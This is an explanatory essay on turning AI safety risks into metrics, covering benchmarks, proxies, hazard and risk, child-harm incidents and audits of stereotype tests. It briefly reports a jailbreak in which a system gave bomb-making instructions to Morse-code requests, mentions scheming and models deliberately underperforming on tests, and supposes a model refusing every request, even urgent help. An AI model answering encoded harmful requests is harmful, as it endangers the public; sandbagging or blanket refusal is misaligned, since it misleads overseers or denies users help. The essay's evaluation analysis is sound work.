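# Turning AI Safety Risks into Measurable Metrics

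## The four steps from a feared harm to a judgement

An AI safety metric is a number used to judge how much danger an AI system poses. One common metric is the share of dangerous requests that a chatbot refuses. These numbers come from safety evaluations, in which testers give a system a set of prompts, score how harmful its responses are, and compare the scores with those of earlier models or with a fixed limit. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), every major AI laboratory now publishes these evaluations before it releases a model, and regulators have begun to treat them as their main evidence.

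Most of the harms people fear from AI systems are hard to measure. Nobody can measure a model's bias or deceptiveness directly, so someone has to decide what counts as a sign of the harm and how to turn those signs into a number. This process can introduce many errors.

A team at Google DeepMind described the usual route. For Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, an evaluation has four steps. Evaluators select a target, such as the risk that a system is biased. They operationalise the target, which means linking it to something observable, and so arrive at a metric. They obtain a measurement. Then they judge the result against some standard of what is good, fair or safe enough. The DeepMind team's own example takes bias as the target and the association between gender and occupation as the metric: how often does an image generator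 draw a man when somebody asks for a surgeon? (The team would repeat the exercise at three layers: the model alone, people using it, and society at large.)

The framework dates from 2023, but reviews from 2025 and 2026 found evaluators still skipping its steps. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models (sets of test tasks with a rule for scoring them). About a fifth had no definition of what they were meant to measure, and nearly half of the definitions given for the rest were open to dispute. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so for most benchmarks a reader cannot tell whether one model's lead over another is due to chance. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 38% tied their definitions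 or measures to an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard.

The same gap appears in high-stakes work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) discusses a safety case that Google DeepMind wrote about scheming. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, and scheming is a model's covert pursuit of goals that its developers do not share. The safety case's top-level claim was that the system would avoid severe harm, but it never defined severe harm. DeepMind had written elsewhere that society, rather than the company, should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers replied that society has reached no consensus, so the company must state what scale of harm it has in mind. To continue the review, they defined severe harm themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties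 from a single incident.

### Construct, indicator, metric, instrument and proxy

A mercury thermometer illustrates most of the vocabulary. Mercury expands as it warms, so people can infer the temperature from the length of the mercury column. Temperature is the construct, an abstract attribute that nobody can observe directly. The length of the column is the indicator, an observable variable that people take as a sign of the construct. The metric is the rule that turns the observation into a reported number, here the scale of degrees on the glass. The measurement instrument is everything used to produce the number. For a thermometer, that means the tube, the mercury and the scale; in AI testing, it means the test questions, the rules for labelling the answers, whoever or whatever applies those rules, and the method of averaging.

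A reading also differs from a result, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains. When the mercury stands at 38, that reading is a fact about the thermometer. The result inferred from it is a claim about the patient's temperature, ideally with a margin of error, and it depends on assumptions, for instance that the thermometer stayed under the tongue long enough.

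A proxy is a quantity that people measure because they can't measure the one that matters. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many universities wanted to keep infected people off campus, but few could run a laboratory test on everyone every morning. Some checked for fever instead, using body temperature as a proxy for infection. Facente, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility and effectiveness of daily temperature screening to detect COVID-19*, followed 2,912 people at the University of California, Berkeley, who reported their temperatures daily and came in for virus tests. Thirty-six of the positive tests had a temperature reported on the same day. None of those temperatures reached 100.4 °F, the official American threshold for fever, so the screening rule would have missed all 36 even if the thermometers were accurate to a tenth of a degree.

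The words "indicator" and "proxy" overlap in practice. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019), which brought this vocabulary from the social sciences to research on fair computing, gives income as an example of a proxy for socioeconomic status. Income is also an indicator, because it is an observable sign of status. Calling something a proxy stresses that it substitutes for the real thing and may diverge from it.

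The terms carry over to AI with little change. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, asked four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of people in 20 occupations. They used five phrasings, such as "a photo of a" followed by the job, and made 20 images with each, which comes to 8,000 images in all. A program called DeepFace labelled every image as showing a man or a woman. The construct is gender bias, and the indicator is the apparent gender of the person in the picture. One of their metrics, the stereotype score, is the distance between the percentage of men and 50:

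stereotype score = |percentage of men − 50|

One version drew men in 83% of its pictures of teachers, so it scored 33 for that occupation. An even split would score 0, and a model that drew only men, or only women, would score 50. The instrument consists of the list of jobs, the phrasings, DeepFace and the formula. The score is a proxy because people fear that such pictures strengthen stereotypes in those who see them, and Gupta and Brown measured only the pictures, not their effect on viewers.

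### Technical choices and value choices

Weidinger and colleagues point out that every step has both a technical side and a normative one, which concerns what ought to matter. The gender and occupation tests illustrate both.

Evaluators selecting a target must choose which kind of output to examine, and that choice depends a good deal on the available tools. Weidinger and colleagues found 83 evaluations of representation harms, such as the misrepresentation of a social group, and 60 of them covered only text. Evaluators must also make a value judgement about whose misrepresentation to look for. Several of the discrimination benchmarks in that collection dealt with binary gender or skin colour and left out age, religion, disability and social class.

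The wording of the prompts is a technical part of operationalising. Across Gupta and Brown's five phrasings, the standard deviation in the percentage of men averaged between 9.6 and 13.3 points, depending on the model, although chance would account for much of that spread because each phrasing had only 20 images. Evaluators make a value choice when they decide that pictures of people at work are the part of bias worth measuring, and they can make it without much debate. In 2018 researchers built two datasets, Winogender and Winobias, to test whether software can tell which person a pronoun refers to. Because the datasets link gender with jobs, others later reused them as general tests of bias. Weidinger and colleagues suspect that this narrow reading of bias also shaped the tests for image generators.

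Measurement requires a labeller, and Gupta and Brown chose DeepFace. Its makers trained it mainly on photographs of real people, so one of the two researchers checked 50 generated images by hand and agreed with the program on 48. A larger check with more reviewers would be a better test of the program's accuracy, but it wouldn't settle whether two labels are enough. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) ran a similar test on commercial image generators for the evaluation company Aymara and also sorted people into men and others. Contreras calls the binary view a limitation but defends it as a clear baseline that others can replicate. People who fit neither label are still left out of the results.

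The last step, judgement, needs a figure to compare the measurement with. Choosing that figure can be technically difficult. For "cleaner", American labour statistics separate janitors, about 29% of whom are women, from maids and housekeepers, about 89% of whom are women, and Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%. A larger choice, which depends on values, is whether a fair image generator should show women in half of its pictures of every job or match women's actual share of the workers in each job. Gupta and Brown computed both comparisons. Alongside the stereotype score, they report an amplification gap, which is the percentage of women in the pictures minus the percentage of women in the US workforce.

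The two measures can give very different results for the same images. Women make up 4% of American construction workers, and the four models drew men in 97 to 100% of their pictures of construction workers. That gives a stereotype score of at least 47 out of 50, but a gap of at most four points. The measures also show different amounts of progress. Between the oldest and newest versions of Stable Diffusion in the study, the average stereotype score went from 28.9 to 29.1, which is no improvement, while the average gap shrank by about a quarter, from −27.1 points to −20.4.

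Women are 87% of American registered nurses. If a model that used to draw women in 60% of its pictures of nurses now draws them in 87%, its gap closes from −27 to 0, but its stereotype score rises from 10 to 37.

In Contreras's data, the choice of standard even reverses the verdict. Men appeared in 22.5% of the images for 25 stereotypically female jobs. That is far too few men compared with parity, but slightly too many compared with the workforce, where men hold on average 17.0% of those jobs in the American figures and 19.7% in the global ones.

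Better statistics would not resolve that disagreement. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes over fairness formulas are really about what fairness is, and that people should openly debate the values involved, because debating in mathematical terms excludes the people the systems affect most. Weidinger and colleagues want the thresholds for acceptable performance to come from legitimate processes, such as democratic institutions or deliberation that includes the affected groups.

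The fever check involved the same sort of decision. If the Berkeley researchers had lowered the threshold from 100.4 °F to 98.7 °F, they would have caught 11 of the 36 infections instead of none, but they would also have flagged 300 of the 4,294 negative results instead of 4. That is about 27 false alarms for each infection caught. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how bad an outbreak is compared with sending healthy people home, which thermometers can't measure.

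### Directed evaluation and exploratory probing

The four steps start from a harm that somebody has already named. Weidinger and colleagues call this directed evaluation. In exploratory evaluation, testers look for harms that nobody has named yet by probing a system or watching how people use it.

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, gives a case that shows why both are necessary. One AI system reliably gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, and people discovered this only after its release. A directed test with a thousand dangerous requests in plain English would never have revealed it. Once testers know about the weakness, they can easily build a directed test for it. They can translate a fixed set of dangerous requests into Morse code, count how many the system answers, and repeat the count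 on the next version.

That count is possible because the testers know in advance what a failure is and how many attempts they will make, both of which are needed to calculate a rate. Explorers start with neither, because they change their questions in response to the answers and often recognise a failure only when they see one. If they find three strange behaviours in last month's model and ten in this month's, the new model may be worse, or the explorers may have had more time or better ideas. Exploration therefore normally produces a list of discoveries rather than a metric, and directed tests can then target those discoveries.

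Some benchmarks take a middle course, searching automatically for new prompts that elicit a harm already on the list. They can still report a rate because the definition of failure stays fixed. Yu and colleagues put 33 of their 210 safety benchmarks in roughly this category. Another 170 tested for predefined risks with predetermined triggers, and five dealt with well-known machine-learning problems that researchers seldom treat as safety issues. Two looked for risks that nobody had foreseen. So the numbers people cite as evidence of safety come overwhelmingly from tests for harms that somebody thought of beforehand, and a good score is very weak evidence about any other harm.

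Even when someone has named the harm, a metric is useful only if it changes as the harm changes. We have good reason to trust a thermometer in this way, because mercury expands regularly as it warms and physicists have anchored the scale to reference points such as the freezing point of water. Even then, we can't say that something at 60 °C is twice as hot as something at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. Safety metrics seldom have any reference points. Yu and colleagues observe that if a model's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, users do not necessarily meet half as much harm, because nobody has established how the score relates to what happens to them.

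*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that evaluations are informative despite such gaps, and that we should ask which claims they establish. It holds that some critics go too far in concluding from the gaps that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. People mostly use safety metrics to compare one model with another, or the same model before and after a fix, so they usually need to know when a change in the metric justifies believing that the harm has changed.

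## Choosing the harm: hazard, exposure and risk

Evaluators can easily confuse a harm with its source when they choose what to measure. Safety engineers distinguish the two, usually with definitions from *Safety aspects* (2014), an ISO/IEC guide for people who draft safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. AI researchers usually add damage to institutions, such as elections. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk is the combination of the probability that harm will occur and its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, adopts the same definitions.

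Exposure and vulnerability are terms from the study of disasters. In PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, exposure means that people and property are located where a hazard can reach them. Vulnerability covers the conditions that make them more susceptible to it, such as poverty. The *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015*, from the United Nations' disaster office (UNISDR), treats risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. ISO/IEC count exposure as part of the probability of harm, along with the chance of a dangerous event and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm.

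A swimming pool is a hazard, and drowning is the harm it can cause. A child playing beside the pool is exposed, and a child who can't swim is also vulnerable. A locked fence lowers the risk by reducing exposure, but the hazard stays the same.

Most AI safety tests measure hazard. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) complain that published attempts to estimate AI risk mostly measure what models can do. They argue that a model's capabilities are sources of risk, so a capability score can feed into a risk estimate but can't replace one.

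### A capable model that few people can misuse

Suppose a developer gives a capable model to 1,000 security researchers and a weaker one to 10 million members of the public. In both groups, one user in a thousand wants to break into a company's network. One researcher tries, with a 50% chance of success, so the expected number of break-ins is 0.5. Ten thousand members of the public try, and 1% of them succeed, which makes 100 break-ins. The capable model is the greater hazard, because each attempt with it is 50 times as likely to work, but the weaker model would cause 200 times as many break-ins.

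If a break-in with the capable model did a thousand times as much damage, that model would rank higher by expected damage despite its few users. Access can also change, and if the capable model leaked to all 10 million people, we should expect 5,000 break-ins. So measuring the hazard is still useful when present harm is low, because it indicates how bad things could get if the restrictions failed.

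Restricting access here reduces the number of attackers. Strictly speaking, it does not reduce exposure, because the people exposed are the companies' staff and customers, and attackers can reach them as easily as before. Exposure in this sense matters more when a chatbot harms its own users. Yu and colleagues estimate that two chatbots with the same 12.5% rate of inadequate replies to suicidal teenagers differ 14-fold in potential harm, largely because far more teenagers use one of them.

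In September 2026, OpenAI rated its model Astra "Critical", the higher of the two danger levels in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and required stronger safeguards. It did so because, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The framework's list of possible safeguards includes limiting access to trusted users. The "Critical" rating describes the hazard, but how much harm Astra causes also depends on who can use it and how well the safeguards work.

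### Where targets come from

Many evaluators start from a taxonomy, which sorts harms into categories. One group of researchers collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and fitted most of them into 24 categories. Such a list helps evaluators avoid overlooking a harm, but they can't use it to decide which harms to test for first.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) ranks the 24 categories using a Delphi study of 272 experts. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated each risk anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their ratings. They ranked dangerous AI capabilities highest, with an estimated 21.5% chance of catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions. They gave competition between developers the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5, but a lower chance of catastrophe, 16.6%.

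Catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society. The scale treats the first two thresholds as equally bad, which, taken literally, implies that a life is worth $100,000. Saeri and colleagues concede that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and they present the percentages as a summary of expert belief rather than real-world frequencies. The ranking is a reasonable guide to what experts worry about, but the percentages deserve little weight.

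Evaluators can also write a scenario that names an actor, a target and a method. For example, a criminal gang might use a chatbot to help write malicious software that locks a hospital's records. The evaluators can ask which steps the gang couldn't manage alone and test whether the model helps with those. In OpenAI's scenario for biological weapons, a novice with basic technical training tries to create a known threat. OpenAI's tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the weapon's release.

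Scenarios connect a test to a harm better than a bare list does, but they take a lot of work. Touzet and colleagues find that published scenarios tend to focus on a single field, such as cyberattacks, and usually leave out part of the chain from hazard to harm.

### Incidents involving children

Incident records start from things that have already gone wrong. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) analysed 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving AI and children. Of these, 1,143 came from a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation; 141 from a public repository called AIAAIC; and 47 from the AI Incident Database. AI had to play a material part in each incident, at least one affected person had to be under 18, and the report had to contain enough detail to classify. Credible potential harm counted as well as actual harm.

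For each incident, the researchers recorded one harm to an individual, one harm to the wider population and one primary failure. After a pilot round, two team members classified each incident independently and then resolved their disagreements. On a sample of 150 incidents, their initial agreement was 0.73 for types of harm and 0.67 for types of failure, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. By convention, values below 0.80 support only tentative conclusions.

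Harms to dignity and identity were the most common, with 475 incidents. Sexualised depictions of children accounted for 316 of these and sexual exploitation for another 131. Psychological harms, including compulsive use and self-harm, followed with 409. Loss of autonomy accounted for 135 and physical harm for 85.

The primary failure was in the model's own behaviour in only 196 incidents (15%). In 779 (59%), it was in how people had designed, deployed or governed the product around the model. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. A test of the detector's outputs would count this as one false alarm. The consequences were serious because the school had no step for a person to confirm the alarm before armed police responded.

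Tests of single outputs also miss harms that build up slowly. In one incident, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot persona. Jiao and colleagues point out that no single message in such a relationship has to break a rule, so a test that scores one reply at a time could pass every message. Yu and colleagues found that 143 of 210 safety benchmarks used only single-turn exchanges.

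Output tests could have caught some of the other harms. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. A simple test would have revealed that the app produced such images, but not how they spread through the school. Jiao and colleagues did not record whether the systems involved had passed any safety tests, so we can't tell from their data how many of the 1,331 incidents better benchmarks would have prevented.

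A more basic weakness is that the counts depend on what people report, so they are good evidence that a harm happens but poor evidence of how common it is. Journalists and courts notice sudden, shocking events more readily than a child's growing dependence on a chatbot. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 50 cases of sexualised images is recorded in a repository, but only one in 5,000 cases of compulsive use. The 316 incidents of sexualisation would then represent 15,800 real cases, and the 79 incidents of compulsive use would represent 395,000. The sources are also mostly in English, and a single product can generate many reports.

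### Who decides, and whose harms get left out

Developers make many of these choices themselves. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group approves the scenarios for severe risks. Senior management accepts or rejects the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a board committee provides oversight.

OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming safety case set their financial threshold at $1 billion, less than a hundredth of OpenAI's. OpenAI says its other safety work covers smaller harms, but those harms don't trigger the framework's strictest rules.

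The experts in the Delphi study judged AI's users and the general public most vulnerable to its risks, and developers and governments most responsible for addressing them. So the people who choose which harms to measure are often not the people who would suffer them. Although the child study set out to record harm to children, all its incidents reached the researchers through journalists, litigants, regulators or companies, and none includes a child's own account. The Delphi study's severity scale had no category for harm to animals or AI systems, although the researchers asked about AI systems' welfare and told the experts to adapt the human-rights category.

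Academic measures also have gaps. In a review subtitled *Connecting AI Ethics Evaluations to System Attributes, Hazards, and Harms*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures from 257 papers. About 90% concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. All 205 measures that dealt with harm to society concerned either people's understanding of AI systems or the resources those systems consume. None covered political, cultural or socio-economic harm. The review also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as a model, to a harm that users experienced. Its search ended in February 2024, so newer work may have filled some of these gaps.

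### What 210 safety benchmarks measure

The January 2026 review by Yu and colleagues gives the best overall picture of what benchmark designers target. The team searched major conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, as well as a preprint library, for benchmark papers that mentioned terms such as safety, bias or privacy. They read the papers in batches and recorded how each benchmark handled risk. They found no new patterns after 160 benchmarks but continued to 210 to make sure. A second author checked each author's classifications.

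| Feature of the benchmark | Benchmarks (of 210) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for known risks with predetermined triggers | 170 | 81% |
| Reports mainly or only a pass or fail rate | 166 | 79% |
| States which risks it leaves out | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |

Reading until nothing new turns up is a good way to find the range of practices, but it doesn't guarantee a representative sample. Yu and colleagues describe the counts as indicative. The figure of 72 is also ambiguous. They write that these benchmarks specify the risks the benchmarks "uncover", but their examples, such as contaminated test data, suggest they mean risks the benchmarks fail to cover.

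The low count for severity matters most here, because severity is half of the definition of risk. In a simple pass or fail rate, an insult and a workable recipe for poison each count as one failure. Only 14 of the 36 benchmarks that grade severity justified their grades with research, industry standards or usage policies. A newer benchmark, *SciHazard* (2026), first rates how dangerous a scientific topic is. It then separately scores how easily someone could act on the model's answer and how much the answer adds to what is already public.

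### Does measurability distort the choice?

Critics of current practice suspect that evaluators look for harms where measurement is easy. The argument has four premises:

1. Evaluators can't test for every harm, so they must choose.
2. They tend to choose harms that are easy to measure.
3. Ease of measurement is a poor guide to how serious a harm is.
4. Harms with a metric get more protection than harms without one.

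If all four are true, people end up with less protection from some serious harms than from some smaller ones.

Evaluators must choose which harms to measure, and there is fair evidence that they prefer what is easy to measure. Rismani and colleagues cite earlier studies in which convenience, precedent and available tools drove the choice of measures, and Touzet and colleagues make a similar complaint about estimates of severe risk. OpenAI made the preference explicit in 2025, when "measurable" became one of its five criteria for tracking a risk closely. The others are that the risk is plausible, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Under these criteria, OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear risks in this way, partly because nobody can fully study them without classified information. Its decision to drop persuasion is weaker evidence, because it cited its definition of severe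 harm and the need for solutions at the level of society. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the criteria may change again.

The premise about seriousness is the most doubtful. The experts in the Delphi study put competition between developers and the concentration of power among their five most severe risks, and it is hard to see how a set of prompts could measure either. Yet their top five also included dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks, both of which AI companies test for extensively. Measurability therefore seems to be of some use in judging how serious a risk is, but unreliable.

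OpenAI's rules support the claim about protection. The company must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the "High" level in a closely tracked category. For risks it can't yet measure well, it mainly commits to more research, though it also sets some precautions. For example, if a model might deliberately underperform in tests, evaluators can assume that its true ability is at the upper end of what is plausible.

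A narrow, measurable target is arguably better than none. A company can't act on a threshold if it can't tell when a model has crossed it, and a repeatable test can at least show whether one known problem has got worse. Developers can also treat hard-to-measure risks as a research problem, as OpenAI proposes, and start testing for them when better methods exist.

That reply is persuasive as long as the narrow test adds to what people know without replacing their other precautions. But an infected student who passed a fever check might have been less careful afterwards. Rismani and colleagues blame how people apply and interpret measures rather than the measures themselves.

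ISO/IEC warn that people take "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, when it only means protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. They therefore recommend writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". Similarly, a developer could report that a model refused 98% of a fixed set of requests for bomb-making instructions, without calling the result a safety score.

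## Defining the harm precisely enough to measure it

Two teams can choose the same harm and still measure different things. If both want to know how often a chatbot demeans people, one might count insults and the other any reply that a reader finds hurtful. Their numbers could be far apart even though neither team made a mistake.

Political scientists have long had this problem with words like "democracy". *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) proposed a four-level scheme for handling it, which *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapted to AI. The first level, the background concept, is the range of things people mean by a word. The second, the systematised concept, is the explicit definition that evaluators choose from that range. The third is the measurement instruments, such as guidelines for annotators, and the fourth is the resulting measurements.

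Evaluators first systematise the background concept into a definition, then operationalise the definition into instruments. They apply the instruments to a set of outputs and interrogate the results by checking whether the instruments and the numbers are valid. In practice, they often return to earlier steps, for example to revise a definition that would cost too much to apply.

Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often jump straight from the background concept to the measurement instruments. They grant that designers of mathematics benchmarks usually do a little informal systematising, such as deciding whether to score the final answer or the reasoning steps.

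### Counting text that demeans people

Wallach and colleagues' main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every possible group and every sense of "demean". They narrow it to three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and one definition, under which text is demeaning if it has dehumanising or offensive associations, or otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity.

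Two readers could still disagree about whether a given sentence fits. The next step is therefore to look in fields such as social psychology and sociolinguistics for patterns of language that researchers use to recognise demeaning text. Wallach and colleagues list five:

- equating a group with an animal
- calling for a group to be treated like animals
- equating a group with an inanimate object
- attributing an object's qualities to a group
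- equating a group with a disease or disorder

Each pattern's indicator is the number of times the pattern occurs in an output. The sum of the five counts is the extent of demeaning text in that output, and adding these sums across outputs gives the total for the whole set.

Suppose a chatbot writes that employees over 40 are rusty machines, that managers should put them out to pasture, and that these employees spread through a company like a disease. That reply scores 3. A second reply, which calls women cattle, scores 1, so the total for the two replies is 4.

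The concept is now fully systematised, but the evaluators still have to decide who will do the counting. Wallach and colleagues consider three kinds of annotator. Sociolinguists are experts at spotting patterns of language, members of the three groups know from experience what demeans them, and crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks) are probably cheapest but may need more training. Whichever annotators are chosen, they need written guidelines that define each pattern, with examples and counterexamples, and a pilot study to find where the guidelines are ambiguous. The evaluators must also decide which outputs to collect, because a total from customer-service chats may not hold for fiction.

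Under the adding rule, a reply that says only that disabled people belong in cages would score 1, while the reply about older employees scores 3. Many people would consider the first reply worse. Evaluators could give some patterns more weight, but they would have to justify the weights.

Few teams define a harm in this much detail, because it takes a lot of work. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help, using three detailed definitions of hate-based rhetoric. A language model wrote one from a single prompt, a group of AI agents wrote another after reviewing the literature and simulating a panel of experts, and the researchers adapted the third from published academic work. An expert on hateful content gave all three the lowest mark for clarity, 1 out of 5.

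For a second concept, digital empathy, a different expert scored clarity at 4 for the single-prompt version, 2 for the published one and 1 for the agents' version. With one expert per concept, these scores are weak evidence about which method is best. The comparison also used OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since overtaken. Even with better drafts, researchers would still have to choose between them. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), a paper on measurement in economics, argues that AI makes it easy to produce ways of measuring a concept but can't determine which one answers a researcher's question.

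### Wrong definition or wrong instrument?

People can object to a measurement of demeaning text because they think its definition is wrong. Wallach et al. imagine a colleague who notices that the definition's five patterns don't cover common slurs, and people with disabilities who point out that being called "inspirational" can demean them too. Training the annotators better would not answer either objection.

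Alternatively, people may accept the definition but think the instrument doesn't measure it correctly. If a software bug omits one of the five counts from the total, a programmer can fix it without any view on what demeans people. Wallach and colleagues want to keep the two disputes separate partly so that more people can take part in the one about the definition. A disabled person can read a list of patterns and say what is missing, but would find that much harder to do by reading the scoring code.

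A definition of harm can be precise and still have nothing to do with safety. Suppose a company defines an output as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". A text search would apply this definition without error, and two laboratories would get the same count, but the company would flag advice on pruning hibiscus and pass a recipe for nerve gas. Lists of banned words take the same approach, and they partly work because slurs are more closely related to harm.

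Suppose a model refuses every request, and evaluators define an unsafe output as one that gives dangerous help. If they send the model 500 dangerous requests, it will score 0% unsafe, which is correct under that definition. If "safe" is only supposed to mean that the model gives no dangerous help, the model is safe but useless, and the evaluators should measure usefulness separately.

But if "safe" was supposed to mean that people come to no harm by relying on the model, the definition is too narrow, because the model would also refuse to tell a parent what to do when a child has swallowed bleach. If the evaluators did count harmful refusals as unsafe but sent only dangerous requests, the definition is fine, and they need a better set of requests. The score is 0% in all these cases, so nobody can tell from the score alone what needs fixing.

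### The audit of stereotype tests

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) shows how badly a test can turn out when its designers never settle on a definition of the harm. The paper audits four stereotyping benchmarks made of paired sentences: StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, and the pronoun tests Winogender and WinoBias. In each StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs pair, one sentence is supposed to express a stereotype and the other to contradict it or express it less. The score is the percentage of pairs in which a language model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, and 50% is supposed to be ideal.

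The salmon in the audit's title comes from a StereoSet test. The test opens with a sentence about liking "Norweigan salmon", and the model must then choose between two sentences about an exchange student. The student stars in art shows and plays in the supposed stereotype, and on the football team in the supposed opposite. StereoSet classifies the test under race.

The misspelling is easy to correct, but the other problems are more serious: Norwegian is a nationality rather than a race, Norwegians are not a historically disadvantaged group, and the opening sentence is about a fish. It is hard to say which answer an unbiased model should prefer.

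Another StereoSet test follows a sentence about Afghanistan with the statement that most people there are Muslim, which is true. According to Wallach and colleagues, the crowdworkers who helped build StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs had only a loose definition of a stereotype, so they had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation counts as one.

Four of the auditors drew up a list of such faults and checked a random sample of 100 tests from each benchmark, or all 120 for Winogender. The last column of the table excludes basic errors such as bad spelling and mismatched grammar.

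| Benchmark | Tests | No faults | No faults beyond basic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, choice of word | 2,106 | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, choice of next sentence | 2,123 | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 1,508 | 3% | 7% |
| Winobias, grammar is enough | 792 | 38% | 48% |
| Winobias, knowledge needed | 792 | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 120 | 58% | 59% |

Samples of 100 have a margin of error of several points, which hardly matters when the figure is 3%. Proofreading wouldn't have fixed these benchmarks, since it would have raised CrowS-Pairs only to 7%. Winogender and Winobias did better, perhaps because researchers wrote the tests themselves, and perhaps because stereotypes about gender and occupation are a much narrower topic than stereotypes in general.

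Faulty tests can hide a real problem. Suppose only 6% of pairs are sound, and a model prefers the stereotype in every one of them but chooses at random in the rest. Its score would be

0.06 × 100 + 0.94 × 50 = 53%

The model stereotypes at every real opportunity, yet its score is three points from the ideal. This case is simplified, because a pair with one fault may still carry some information and a badly matched pair can push the score in either direction. The auditors also had to judge what counts as a fault, but they checked only whether each benchmark had a clear theory of stereotyping and did not require a particular one.

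Later tests fixed some of these problems. Gupta and Brown's pictures of workers, for example, avoid badly matched sentences because the model produces the material itself. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) examined three newer metrics for stereotyping. One identifies words that distinguish a model's descriptions of one group from its descriptions of another, such as Black women and White women. Another scores the positive and negative emotion in the words a model associates with each group. The paper found that the three metrics use methods and scales that can't be compared, and that a difference in emotion may simply suit the context. The designers of newer tests still don't agree on what their tests measure.

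*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines stereotyping, demeaning and erasure using the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between what people do in saying something and the effect it has on others. Shouting "thin ice!" is an act of warning, and the fright it causes is an effect. The paper treats a system's output as the act and the harm as its effect in the world, so evaluators can count the acts in a model's outputs without assuming that every one hurts somebody.

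The script for the practitioner interviews in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) still used StereoSet to explain what a benchmark is. This suggests that StereoSet remained a familiar example four years after the audit, though using it as an example doesn't imply endorsement.

### Can the test be the definition?

One way to avoid arguments about definitions is to say that a concept is whatever its test measures. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed something like this in 1927, and philosophers call the view operationalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman had practical reasons to worry about measurement, because he created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him and every known gauge broke down. "We mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations," he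 wrote. Taken strictly, this view makes length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing a beam of light two different concepts. A model's deceptiveness would likewise be nothing more than its score on a particular test of deception.

The view has attractions. Bridgman took it from Einstein, who saw that calling two distant events simultaneous means nothing definite until somebody specifies how to judge it. Similarly, a developer who calls a new model "less deceptive" hasn't told us much until we know which test the developer used. Bridgman also warned against assuming that two methods measure the same thing because they share a name. He would allow the shared name if the methods gave the same results wherever both could be used, a rule that could also help designers of bias tests.

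However, operationalism has a serious flaw as a theory of what words mean. The philosopher Donald Gillies objected that if the method of measurement defines the concept, there is no point in asking whether the method is valid. Under strict operationalism, the hibiscus company can't be wrong, because "unsafe" just means "contains the word hibiscus". The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that science would end up with an endless number of separate concepts. The 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed would measure 210 kinds of safety, so their results could never contradict each other. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his statement was "obviously going too far" when taken out of context.

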